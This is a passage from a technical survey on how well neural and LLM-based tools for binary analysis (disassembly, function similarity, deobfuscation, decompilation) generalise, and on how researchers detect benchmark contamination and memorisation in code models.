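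The protected binaries came from three compilers. If these were among the newer versions, part of the improvement may come from training and testing on the same compilers. Even so, what XDA learned from the older compilers evidently worked less well on newer ones.

### Deliberately altered binaries

Bundt and colleagues then altered binaries by adding short stretches of code that never run. The programs behaved as before and their functions stayed where they were. IDA Pro's scores hardly changed, and the neural systems' scores fell only a little when the added code was not chosen to cause errors. When it was, DeepDi's median F1 score fell well below 0.25 at every optimisation level tested, and it reported only four functions in one library that has 6,679.

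Training XDA on altered examples helped with those alterations but made it worse at its ordinary work:

| Training data | F1 on ordinary protected binaries | F1 on altered binaries |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen compilers, with size optimisation | 0.924 | 0.198 |
| The same, plus harmless padding | 0.935 | 0.338 |
| The same, plus altered binaries | 0.810 | 0.938 |

When they searched for new alterations that would fool the retrained model, its score fell again, to 0.488. Two further variations gave 0.427 and 0.430. All three scores are still higher than the original 0.198, so some of what XDA learned may have carried over. The results varied widely between binaries, with a standard deviation of 0.317.

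### Syntax or narrow training data

Bundt and colleagues take these results as support for their conjecture that such systems learn syntax and not semantics, and they blame components borrowed from language processing and similar fields. Another possible explanation is that the systems had seen too few kinds of binary. The gains from newer compilers fit both explanations, because a system that learns only surface patterns would also improve when given the missing ones.

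A better test is whether training on some variations helps with others that the training data left out. Training on older versions of GCC did little to improve results on the protected binaries, and training on one set of alterations gave limited protection against the next. Both results suggest pattern matching, but they do not show that the network's design caused it, because the altered training set added only 75 files, all with the same kind of change. XDA might have learned a more general rule from a much more varied set.

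DeepDi's results also complicate the idea that semantic information is the remedy. Its graph represents which instructions can follow which, and it did far better than XDA on an unfamiliar compiler, but it was easy to mislead with code that never runs.

The word "semantics" also fits this task awkwardly, because what a program does when it runs does not fully determine where its functions begin. A compiler can merge two functions into one without changing the result. Some boundaries can be recognised only by convention. Yu and colleagues describe a sequence inside a function (a return, then padding, then an instruction that reads memory) that looks like the start of a new function even to people. Matching patterns is therefore a legitimate part of the task, but relying on them is a fault when better evidence is available. IDA Pro's steady scores on the altered binaries show that such evidence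 remained for most functions.

### Disa and wider training data

*Disa* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides a further test of the rival explanation. Like DeepDi, it decodes every possible instruction, but it then uses attention to relate up to 512 candidates at a time, which gives it far more context than seven instructions. Tady, a 2025 neural disassembler listed by Shimane and colleagues, is less relevant here because it aims to prevent structurally inconsistent output, which is a different problem from unfamiliar compilers.

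They trained Disa on binaries from GCC, Clang, Intel's compiler and Microsoft's, and retrained XDA on the same data. The retrained XDA found 94% to 97% of the function starts in Windows binaries from Microsoft's compiler, where Yu and colleagues had measured less than 4%. The two studies used different programs, but the difference is large enough to suggest that narrow training data caused much of the earlier failure.

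Disa generalised somewhat better than its predecessors. On real programs new to all the systems, its F1 score for function starts was 1.8 points higher than the other neural systems' score. IDA Pro did best on glibc, a library that most Linux systems depend on. Glibc has more complicated function starts and some hand-written machine instructions.

Wang and colleagues found that models trained only on O0 binaries were "extremely weak" at identifying functions at other optimisation levels, in contrast to Pei and colleagues' results for XDA. Wang and colleagues also tested unusual combinations of compiler options that an automatic search had chosen to make each binary as different as possible from its O0 version. For models trained at O0, these combinations made functions much harder to find but had little effect on the detection of individual instructions. Yu and colleagues saw the same contrast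 between the function and instruction stages of DeepDi.

On obfuscated binaries, the effect of a model's training data depends on its design. None of the models in the next table trained on obfuscated code. "Wide" models trained on Linux and Windows binaries, and "Linux" models only on 64-bit Linux binaries. The figures are F1 scores for finding function starts, averaged over optimisation levels O0 to O3.

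| Obfuscation tool and system | Disa, wide | Disa, Linux | XDA, wide | XDA, Linux | IDA Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscator-LLVM, Linux | 0.926 | 0.995 | 0.896 | 0.900 | 0.965 |
| desync-cc, Linux | 0.943 | 0.924 | 0.794 | 0.875 | 0.168 |
| Tigress, Windows | 0.917 | 0.767 | 0.785 | 0.783 | 0.799 |

On the Windows binaries, wider training raised Disa's score by 0.15 but left XDA's unchanged, so the extra data helped only with the newer design. On the Linux binaries, wider training lowered the score in three of the four comparisons. IDA Pro's failure on desync-cc, a tool that makes disassemblers decode from the wrong byte, shows that hand-written rules can be just as brittle when their assumptions fail.

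Narrow training data thus explains much of the neural systems' trouble with unfamiliar compilers, but training on new data helps mainly with conventions that resemble those in that data. A developer relying on such a detector needs to test it on compilers and settings absent from its training data, because a high score on new programs from familiar compilers is weak evidence that it will work on unfamiliar ones.

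## Benchmarks of machine-code similarity and deobfuscation

Binary function similarity is the task of judging whether two pieces of machine code come from the same or equivalent source. Once an analyst has found the functions in a stripped binary, this comparison can show whether any of them match known code. For example, a router's firmware may contain a vulnerable function from an open-source library, compiled with unusual settings and without its name.

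Models often do worse at judging machine-code similarity when the compiler changes or the code is obfuscated. They may have learned a shortcut, but the drop could also occur because the compiler removed information, the task became harder, or the training data was too narrow. Experiments differ in how many of these explanations they can rule out.

### Comparing functions as vectors

Most neural systems for this task give each function as a whole one embedding, or vector. They compare two vectors u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

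similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A good model should place the O0 and O3 versions of one source function close together and unrelated functions further apart. Suppose that a model uses only two numbers per function and gives the O0 version of an addition function the vector (3, 4). The analyst compares it with a database of three O3 functions:

| O3 function | Vector | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
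| Addition | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| Sorting | (0, 5) | 0.80 |
| Printing | (5, 0) | 0.60 |

Suppose a model searches for the O3 versions of three functions, given their O0 versions. It ranks the correct match first for one function, second for the sorting function and third for the printing function. Recall@1, the share of searches with the right answer in first place, is then 1/3, and Recall@2 is 2/3. The mean reciprocal rank, which gives partial credit for lower places, is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 ≈ 0.61.

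Many papers instead report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a matching pair gets a higher similarity score than a non-matching one. Random guessing gives 0.5. A high AUC can make a model look better at finding the right function than it is. With an AUC of 0.95 and 100 wrong functions in the database, about five of them will on average rank above the right one.

Ul Haq and Caballero (2019), in *A Survey of Binary Code Similarity*, distinguish identical code, which has the same form, from equivalent code, which has the same behaviour. Because equivalence is undecidable in general, benchmarks usually count two functions as a match if they come from the same source code. A model can therefore score well by recognising traces of the source that survive compilation, such as constants or the number of calls, without working out what the function does.

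### Simple features and unreliable scores

*Revisiting Binary Code Similarity Analysis using Interpretable Feature Engineering and Lessons Learned* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) introduced BinKit, a benchmark made by compiling 51 software packages with 1,352 combinations of compilers, options and processor types. It contains 243,128 binaries and about 36 million functions. The paper's tool, TikNib, compares simple counts without using a neural network. For example, a function that makes ten calls in one version and eight in another differs by 20% on that feature.

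TikNib was about as accurate as VulSeeker, a deep-learning system. Many of the counts changed little between compilers and processors, contrary to the common assumption that recompiled binaries are radically different. When Kim and colleagues added recovered information about variable types, TikNib's accuracy rose above 99% on all their benchmarks, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from information lost in compilation.

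Published scores were also hard to check. Of 43 papers that Kim and colleagues reviewed, only ten had released all their code and only two their whole dataset. Marcelli, Graziano and colleagues (2022) found in *How Machine Learning Is Solving the Binary Function Similarity Problem* that released code was often incomplete or differed from the published method. They re-implemented ten approaches, compared them on the same data, and found that many were about equally accurate, despite published claims of steady improvement.

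Simple methods did well when the binaries being compared differed in only one way. A method that hashes raw bytes had an AUC of 0.99 when only the compiler version differed, and 0.92 when only the optimisation level differed. When the compiler, optimisation level and processor could all differ, its AUC fell to 0.55, barely better than guessing.

On that mixed test, most of the neural models had an AUC between 0.77 and 0.87, but their Recall@1 ranged from 0.07 to 0.45. One of the best models used the control-flow graph, a map of a function's blocks of instructions and the jumps between them. Its AUC was 0.86 with counts of the instructions in each block and 0.87 with no information about the instructions, although removing the counts reduced its Recall@1 from 0.45 to 0.33. The graph's shape was therefore enough for a high AUC, even though a function that adds and one that subtracts can have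 graphs of the same shape.

The test also made graph shape more reliable than usual. Marcelli and colleagues disabled function inlining and excluded functions with fewer than five basic blocks, about two-thirds of the total.

### Which changes broke which models

*Fool Me If You Can* (Uhm, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six similarity models on eight kinds of semantics-preserving transformation, using 9,565 altered versions of 620 binaries. The table gives recall, here the share of matching pairs that a model recognised, before and after two groups of changes. One group consists of small changes within blocks, such as replacing instructions with equivalent ones and exchanging registers. The other is reordering, which moves whole blocks to different places in the file and adjusts the jumps to match.

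| Model | What it uses | Changes within blocks | Reordered blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genius | control-flow graph | 0.943 → 0.564 | 0.952 → 0.907 |
| Gemini | control-flow graph | 0.886 → 0.554 | 0.905 → 0.857 |
| SAFE | instruction sequence | 0.782 → 0.509 | 0.762 → 0.695 |
| BinShot | instruction sequence | 0.953 → 0.271 | 0.972 → 0.036 |
| Asm2Vec | sampled paths through the function | 0.819 → 0.733 | 0.698 → 0.687 |
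| Trex | instructions, after training on short emulated runs | 0.905 → 0.831 | 0.897 → 0.861 |

Each model was most vulnerable to changes in the representation it relied on. BinShot had the highest recall on the original binaries and by far the lowest on the altered ones. Reordering leaves the control-flow graph unchanged, so it did little harm to Genius and Gemini. Control-flow flattening changes the graph and lowered Genius's recall by 0.67 and Gemini's by 0.61, compared with 0.19 for Asm2Vec. BinShot, which doesn't use the graph, withstood flattening relatively well.

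Uhm and colleagues suggest that Asm2Vec and Trex lost less recall because their features reflect how a program runs. Asm2Vec follows random paths through the control-flow graph, and a path stays the same when its blocks move elsewhere in the file. But Asm2Vec never runs the program, and following paths protects it only against some changes. Unreachable instructions at the start of a function hardly affected it, because its paths skip them, but its recall dropped sharply when the added instructions ran and cancelled each other out. A model that tracked the program's values would have detected that these instructions had no net effect. Asm2Vec also started with the lowest recall in the reordering test, so its recall had less room to fall.

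The clearest sign of a shortcut comes from pairs of unrelated functions. Uhm and colleagues chose instructions that would mislead BinShot and inserted them into one function of each pair, where they never run. With up to 20 added instructions, BinShot classified 61% to 98% of the pairs as similar, depending on the target function, and with up to 100, at least 98.9%. All the original instructions remained, so lost information can't explain the errors. The other models still classified most of these pairs correctly, so the misleading patterns were partly specific to BinShot. However, these are worst cases, and Uhm and colleagues did not test how much training on altered code would help.

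### Different programs for the same task

A model could survive every recompilation and still recognise only the source code's structure. Fan, Won and colleagues (2026), in *EXHIB*, therefore sort differences between functions into three levels:

- low: another processor, compiler or optimisation level
- mid: obfuscation
- high: separately written programs that do the same job

For the high level, they used solutions to programming-contest problems. Two solutions count as a match only when written for the same problem. They tested nine systems on these solutions and four other datasets. In the first three columns below, the paired functions differ only in optimisation level. All figures except those in the last column are AUCs.

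| System | Standard software | Firmware | Malware | Obfuscated | Contest solutions | Contest solutions, Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCatalog | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| FunctionSimSearch | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Asm2Vec | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Massarelli et al. | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Gemini | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
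| SAFE | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Zeek | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Trex | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| HermesSim | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.21 |

HermesSim was nearly perfect on standard software, firmware and obfuscated code, but one of the weaker systems on contest solutions. Its Recall@1 there was lower than that of FCatalog, which hashes raw bytes without any learning. HermesSim represents a function as a graph of operations and the values that pass between them, and leaves out details that don't affect the result. That makes it very good at recognising the same computation in different forms, but not at recognising that two different computations give the same answer.

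One contest problem is to decide whether a train from station X to station Y stops at station Z. Most solutions check whether Z lies between X and Y, but one moves the train along one station at a time in a loop and records whether it reaches Z. This solution appeared in all five of the matching pairs that HermesSim scored lowest. The programs are equivalent only for inputs that the problem allows. If X, Y and Z were all the same station, the loop would output "Yes" and the comparison would output "No".

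Trex gave most pairs involving the loop a higher score, which Fan and colleagues attribute to its use of short execution traces. Traces are a doubtful explanation for the overall results. Marcelli and colleagues point out that Trex uses emulation only in pretraining and compares functions using only their instructions. SAFE and Gemini, which use no traces, also had slightly higher AUCs than Trex on the contest solutions.

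Fan and colleagues retrained every system except Trex on each dataset, so unfamiliar data alone doesn't explain the drop on contest solutions. But they had only 2,322 contest functions for training, compared with about 1.25 million from standard software. Recognising that a loop and a formula compute the same result is also harder than recognising a recompiled loop. The results show that success on the low and mid levels doesn't carry over to the high one, but they don't distinguish reliance on source structure from too little training data as the cause.

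HermesSim's low score on contest solutions matters little to an analyst searching for copies of a vulnerable library function. The analyst wants functions compiled from the same source code, since a separately written function that does the same job may not have the flaw. The low score is a problem only for the claim that such a model has learned program semantics.

### Language models that undo obfuscation

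*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) sets a more demanding task than scoring similarity. A language model receives decompiled code from an obfuscated binary and must write a clear version with the same behaviour. The benchmark starts from 2,092 C and C++ programs and uses six kinds of obfuscation, with one applied at level 1 and all six at level 6.

The benchmark scores each answer in four ways: overlap with the wording of the unobfuscated code, semantic preservation, simplicity (measured by how unpredictable the tokens are) and an estimate of the effort needed to read the code. Decompiled code usually can't run as it stands, so the semantic score doesn't come from tests. It is a weighted sum:

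score = 0.55 × embedding similarity + 0.45 × overlap in parameters, global variables, calls and return values

If the embeddings have a similarity of 0.8 and the two versions share half of these items, the score is 0.665. The embeddings come from another language model, which may itself respond to surface patterns, so the score is only indirect evidence about behaviour.

These are the results for control-flow flattening:

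| Code or system | Wording (%) | Semantic score (%) | Reading effort (×10⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated code, unchanged | 27.1 | 68.2 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.8 | 67.3 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 26.7 | 78.2 | 10.5 |
| OpenAI o1 (reasoning) | 36.7 | 65.4 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 46.0 | 72.2 | 8.8 |
| ReCopilot (trained on binary analysis) | 26.8 | 73.7 | 16.1 |
| ChatDEOB (trained on deobfuscation) | 48.9 | 74.0 | 13.6 |
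| D810 (hand-written rules) | 83.0 | 75.2 | 6.3 |

Both reasoning models made the code easier to read, but only DeepSeek-R1 raised the semantic score. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it answers, had the highest semantic score, though differences of a few points may not mean much. ReCopilot hardly changed the code's wording or how hard it was to read, but it raised the semantic score by five points.

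The advantage of reasoning is clearer under heavy obfuscation. At level 6, DeepSeek-R1 had a semantic score of 62.9%, compared with 58.3% for ChatDEOB and 54.6% for ReCopilot. At level 1, ChatDEOB had the highest score, 78.2%. ChatDEOB and ReCopilot are versions of the same small model, so their results suggest that training on deobfuscation helps more than broad training on binary analysis.

ChatDEOB's largest advantage was on an obfuscation that splits a simple assignment into several steps. It scored 85%, while the other language models scored between 56% and 61%. It had trained on separate examples from the same collection of programs, so it may have learned to reverse that particular pattern. Its drop under combined obfuscations fits this explanation, though combined obfuscations are also harder.

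The paper also compared two models across processor types. CodeLlama, a 2023 code model, did noticeably worse on code for ARM processors, which most phones use, than on code for ordinary PCs. DeepSeek-R1 kept a semantic score of 72.3% on ARM. The paper suggests that CodeLlama's training data contained less ARM code, but decompiled ARM code also tends to be longer, which may contribute to the gap.

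Names made little difference in this task. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.1% with names in the binary and 69.7% without them. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about models available in late 2026.

### Decompilation and missing information

Researchers can test the behaviour of code decompiled by a language model more directly, by compiling and running it. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) reports both the recompilation rate, which is the share of outputs that compile, and the re-execution rate, which is the share that also pass a set of tests. Code that returns 0 for every input can compile but fail the tests.

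Studies differ even in how they measure recompilability. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) defines recompilable code as code that a compiler accepts without manual repair. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026), which tests five decompilers on 640 binaries, first allows a language model up to 50 rounds of repairs. Kohli and colleagues describe a study of programs written in Dart in which text similarity and compilation success diverged from functional correctness, so a decompiler can produce plausible code that compiles but does the wrong thing.

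The test programs are often unrepresentative as well. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) notes that researchers mostly use a few highly constrained benchmarks, including C versions of HumanEval and a similar set of small exercises. Real projects define their own data structures and helper functions, and language models that tidy up a decompiler's output tend to replace them. A good score on small exercises therefore doesn't show that a model would preserve a real project's behaviour.

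But some failures are not the model's fault. Ashok, Divakaran and Balachandran (2026), in *ExeBench-FHD*, found nine problems in ExeBench, one of the most widely used benchmarks. Three of them leave a model without information it needs. For example, these two functions can compile to the same instructions on Linux:

```
double scale(int n, double x) { return n * x; }
double scale(double x, int n) { return n * x; }
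```

Compilers pass integers and floating-point numbers in separate registers, so the machine code doesn't show whether an integer parameter came before or after a floating-point one. A model that guesses the wrong order can fail the test even if it reproduces the calculation correctly. In other cases, the compiler leaves no trace of an unused parameter, or the function reads a constant that is stored elsewhere in the binary and not included in the benchmark.

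Ashok and colleagues added the missing information and tested GPT 6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, on code compiled at O2 for four types of processor. The largest gains in its re-execution rate were 26.5% on functions that read stored constants, 19.1% on functions with mixed parameter types and 21.0% on functions with unused parameters. Because the model stayed the same, these gains show that missing information had caused some of its failures. The test did not identify the causes of the remaining failures, which could include shortcuts and ordinary mistakes on difficult code.

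## Tests for memorised answers

Memorised answers can make a model look better than it is. Most coding benchmarks come from public code, which language models also train on, so a model's training data may already include a test problem and its solution. Researchers call this contamination.

Suppose a published exercise asks what `total(10)` returns, where `total` adds up the whole numbers from 1 to its argument. A model that outputs 55 may have computed the sum or memorised the answer. To help tell which, a tester can ask for `total(12)`, which returns 78. A model that still outputs 55 has probably recalled the published answer. A tester can also ask for details that the prompt doesn't contain, use problems written after the model's training ended, or move the task to an unfamiliar programming language. Results from newer problems and unfamiliar languages are harder to interpret, because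 a lower score may only reflect a more difficult task.

### Duplicated code

Before large language models, the main worry was copied code. Programmers copy files from one project to another, so a dataset collected from public projects contains many near-identical functions. A random split then puts some copies in the training data and others in the test data. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) examines how this inflates scores.

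Suppose a dataset has 10,000 functions, 4,000 of which form pairs of near-identical copies, and a random split puts 80% of the functions in the training data. About 800 of the 2,000 test functions then have a twin somewhere, and about 640 have a twin in the training data. Model A mostly memorises, and model B has learned a more general rule:

| | 640 functions with a copy in training | 1,360 other functions | Whole test | Test without the copies |
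|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 50% | 64.4% | 50% |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Model A scores higher on the whole test but ten points lower on new code. A test function is more likely to have a copy in the training data when more copies of it exist. If it has four other copies, each with an 80% chance of being in the training data, the chance that at least one is there is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%.

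### Wrong labels

Researchers can measure a model's capacity to memorise by training it on labels that no rule predicts. Rabin and colleagues did this in *Memorization and Generalization in Neural Code Intelligence Models* (2021) by adding wrong labels to the training data. Code2Vec, a method-naming network, fit the training data with wrong labels nearly as well as the original data. Code2Seq could not fit the wrong labels completely. When at least 75% of the labels were wrong, networks trained to detect misused variables barely learned to locate bugs and ended up classifying every program as bug-free.

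Code2Vec evidently had enough capacity to store its training examples, so its training score didn't indicate whether it had learned a rule. The experiment doesn't show that it memorised as much when the labels were correct. Confidence was a better sign, since models that had to memorise were rarely very confident in their predictions on programs outside the training set.

### Old outputs for new inputs

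Le and colleagues changed the inputs to published programs and found that some models still returned the outputs for the original inputs. Models did this less often when the names in the programs were changed too. On LiveCodeBench, Llama 4 Maverick returned the old output 9 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike names and 3 times with misleading names. These matches are unlikely to be coincidences, because Le and colleagues left out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false.

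Le and colleagues infer that names act as retrieval cues, because the old output appeared less often after renaming. The program's behaviour and the new input were the same in every version, so renaming should not have made the old output less common if a model was working out the answer. Look-alike names make a program harder to follow, so ordinary mistakes should have become more common. But a model that had stored the program's text with its output would retrieve that output more easily when the text closely resembled the stored version.

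Changing the layout or the order of the functions might disrupt recall as much as changing the names does, and testing this would require a direct comparison. The old output is still more specific evidence of recall than a lower score. In Spiess and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points when only the inputs changed, but slightly more when only the prompt changed.

The numbers are also very small. Llama 4 returned the old output for only 9 of the 96 selected LiveCodeBench programs. That count dropped to 3, and even if all six changes went in the same direction, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided about 3% of the time. GPT-4o's drop from 13 to 2 is stronger evidence, but DeepSeek V3 returned an old output only twice, both times on ClassEval. The test therefore shows that recall happens, but gives little evidence of how much it raises benchmark scores.

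### Details missing from the prompt

If a model correctly states something that its prompt left out, it must have inferred it or learned it earlier. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They gave each model a bug report and the project's name, but none of the project's files, and asked which file needed changing.

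In a second test, the model received the faulty file with the relevant functions removed, and had to write them using only their names, the bug report and the rest of the file. The test measured how many of the five-token sequences in the model's answer also occurred in the real fix. The table gives results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on the first test and Claude 4 Opus on the second.

| Source of the bug reports | o3: correct file | o3: correct file when the report mentions no path | Claude 4 Opus: overlap with the real fix |
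|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% | 34.9% |
| Full SWE-bench, outside the Verified set | 69% | 63% | 28.7% |
| Mostly newer reports from the same projects | 59% | 50% | 18.2% |
| Other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% | 13.9% |

(The paper's summary gives 53% as the highest file score on other projects, but its chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus.)

Liang and colleagues attribute the gaps to two kinds of memory, one of particular tasks and one of the 12 projects in SWE-bench. But someone who knows a project well can often guess the right file from a bug report without having read about that bug. Human reviewers also removed tasks with unclear descriptions from the Verified set, so its reports may be easier to interpret. Newer reports may concern files that did not exist when the model was trained.

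Reproducing the wording of a fix is harder to explain this way. In a third test, the models received only the code just before each change and had to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Some passages are short enough to guess, and Liang and colleagues did not run this test on other benchmarks, so it is unclear how many of these matches came from memory.

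### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an automated search for memorised tasks. GPT-5 was given each task's description, fix and tests, and had 15 turns to elicit details of the task from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For the strongest cases, a second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

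All three models reproduced the real fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier but gave the new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Its answer also returned early when the password was missing, as the real fix does, although the hint hadn't mentioned that case.

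Memorised knowledge can help a model pass an unfair test. One task's hidden tests need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The task was one of 31 that the model solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible.

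OpenAI also reviewed 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had serious faults, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions or checked for features that the description left out. A model that scored much above 84% would therefore have to pass some of these faulty tasks, and remembering the original fix would help. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, now marks the benchmark as "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

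OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real programming ability. Its examples prove that the models had memorised some tasks, but they don't show how much memorisation raised the overall scores. The models may also have been able to solve some of those tasks without having memorised them.

OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its search on that benchmark found fewer and milder cases, and no complete fix reproduced word for word. It later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but about 30% of the tasks are broken. With a score of 80.3%, the best model must have passed some of the broken tasks. That doesn't necessarily indicate memorisation, because some of them have tests too weak to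 catch an incomplete fix.

### Rewritten problems and newer problems

Rewriting a known problem makes it look less familiar while keeping its difficulty roughly constant. Before running their renaming experiment on coding agents, Chen and colleagues tested what the models had memorised. Human experts showed the models each bug report piece by piece and checked the responses for correct details they had not yet revealed. For every model, they found clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks. On more than 18%, the model recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests.

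Renaming and their other rewrites together lowered every model's score:

| Model | Bugs fixed, original | Bugs fixed, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini's loss is the largest, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. Rewording the bug report alone made no difference to the two GPT models and lowered DeepSeek's score by two points. If the models had been matching a remembered report to a remembered fix, rewording should have lowered their scores more. Their memory seems to be tied more closely to the names in the project. But those names also help an agent search, so part of the loss may come from less effective searching.

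Chen and colleagues used newer bugs as a control, and even without any rewriting, GPT-5.4-mini scored almost 30 points lower on them than on the older bugs. This difference may not be due to memory, because the newer bugs come from another collection and may be harder.

An older model can help to separate memorisation from a difference in difficulty. Suppose a model whose training ended before either set existed solves 40% of the older problems and 30% of the newer ones. This suggests the older problems are easier by about ten points. If a later model, trained on the older set but not the newer one, solves 70% and 45%, memorisation could account for about 15 points of its 25-point gap. This estimate is rough because the difference in difficulty may not affect a stronger model's scores by the same amount.

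### Rare languages

A model is unlikely to have memorised many solutions in a language that hardly anyone uses. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, wrote 80 standard programming problems and asked five models to solve them in esoteric languages, which their inventors made deliberately awkward. Brainfuck, for example, has eight one-character commands that work on a row of memory cells. To add the number in one cell to the next cell, a programmer writes:

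```
[->+<]
```

The brackets repeat the commands inside them until the current cell is zero. Each pass subtracts 1 from that cell, moves right, adds 1 there and moves back.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. None of them solved more than 11.2% in any of the five esoteric languages, even with the language's documentation in the prompt and five attempts with error messages after each. Three worked examples in the prompt raised the average by only 0.8 points. Sharma and Chopra cite a larger gain from *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language based on Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

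The type of error depended on the language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, where execution moves around a two-dimensional grid, GPT-5.4's programs usually ran but often gave wrong results. In Whitespace, which uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and in two other very rare languages, 70% to 100% of its programs failed before they could run.

A follow-up experiment makes it much less plausible that the models' skill in Python is mostly recall, as these results could suggest. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave agents the same problems in four of the languages, this time with files to edit and unlimited use of an interpreter to run their programs. Each agent could submit three answers per problem to hidden tests.

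| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Average of four esoteric languages | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 78.2% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% | 5.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% | 5.0% |

In Whitespace, GPT-5.4 went from 0% to 100%. In Brainfuck, the two strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. On one problem, Opus 4.6 failed with 1,884 bytes of handwritten Brainfuck, then wrote a generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, Opus 4.6 solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Both scores were still far above the 6.2% that GPT-5.4 had reached without the agent's tools.

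The low scores in the first experiment thus came largely from having to write fragile code with little chance to test it, which would trouble a good Python programmer too. Kimi K2.5 came within three points of Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified but solved far fewer of the esoteric problems. This could mean that familiarity raises its SWE-bench score, or that it is worse at building tools for itself. For Sonnet 4.6, the results favour the second explanation, because a library of general helper code containing no solutions raised its Brainfuck score from 12 problems to 64.

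High scores don't rule out memorisation either, because the problems are standard ones, such as sorting numbers or finding a greatest common divisor. An agent could recall the method from Python and work out only how to express it in Brainfuck. The experiment is good evidence that the strongest agents can learn to use an unfamiliar language, but weaker evidence that they devised the solutions themselves.

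Even within one rare language, results depend heavily on the task. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM, a language for symbolic algebra, without giving them its documentation. On one set of 100 tasks, no model wrote a valid program. On another set of 32, GLM-5.3 completed 46.9%, and GLM-5.2, which had failed every task in the first set, completed 40.6%. The second set is closer to general symbolic programming and depends less on FORM's own idioms. A stricter check confirmed some of these successes: GLM-5.3 solved 7 of the 22 tasks that have a definite output.

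### Familiar symbols with new meanings

An invented language can keep ordinary symbols and change what they mean, so that the remembered meaning leads to a wrong answer. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, did this with a small version of C. They gave each model a program and formal rules for running it, and asked for the final values of its variables. In one version, `+` and `-` exchanged meanings, as did `<` and `>` and other pairs. For example:

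```
x = 10;
while (x > 4) { x = x - 3; }
```

In ordinary C, x goes from 10 to 7 to 4, and the loop stops. Under the swapped rules, `x > 4` means "x is less than 4". This is false at the start, so the loop never runs and x stays at 10. A model that answers 4 has used the familiar meanings instead of the swapped ones.

Another version replaced the operators and keywords with characters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script. These characters have no familiar programming meaning that could interfere, so the model has to rely on the rules. The human-written programs also used random strings as variable names, which removed another cue.

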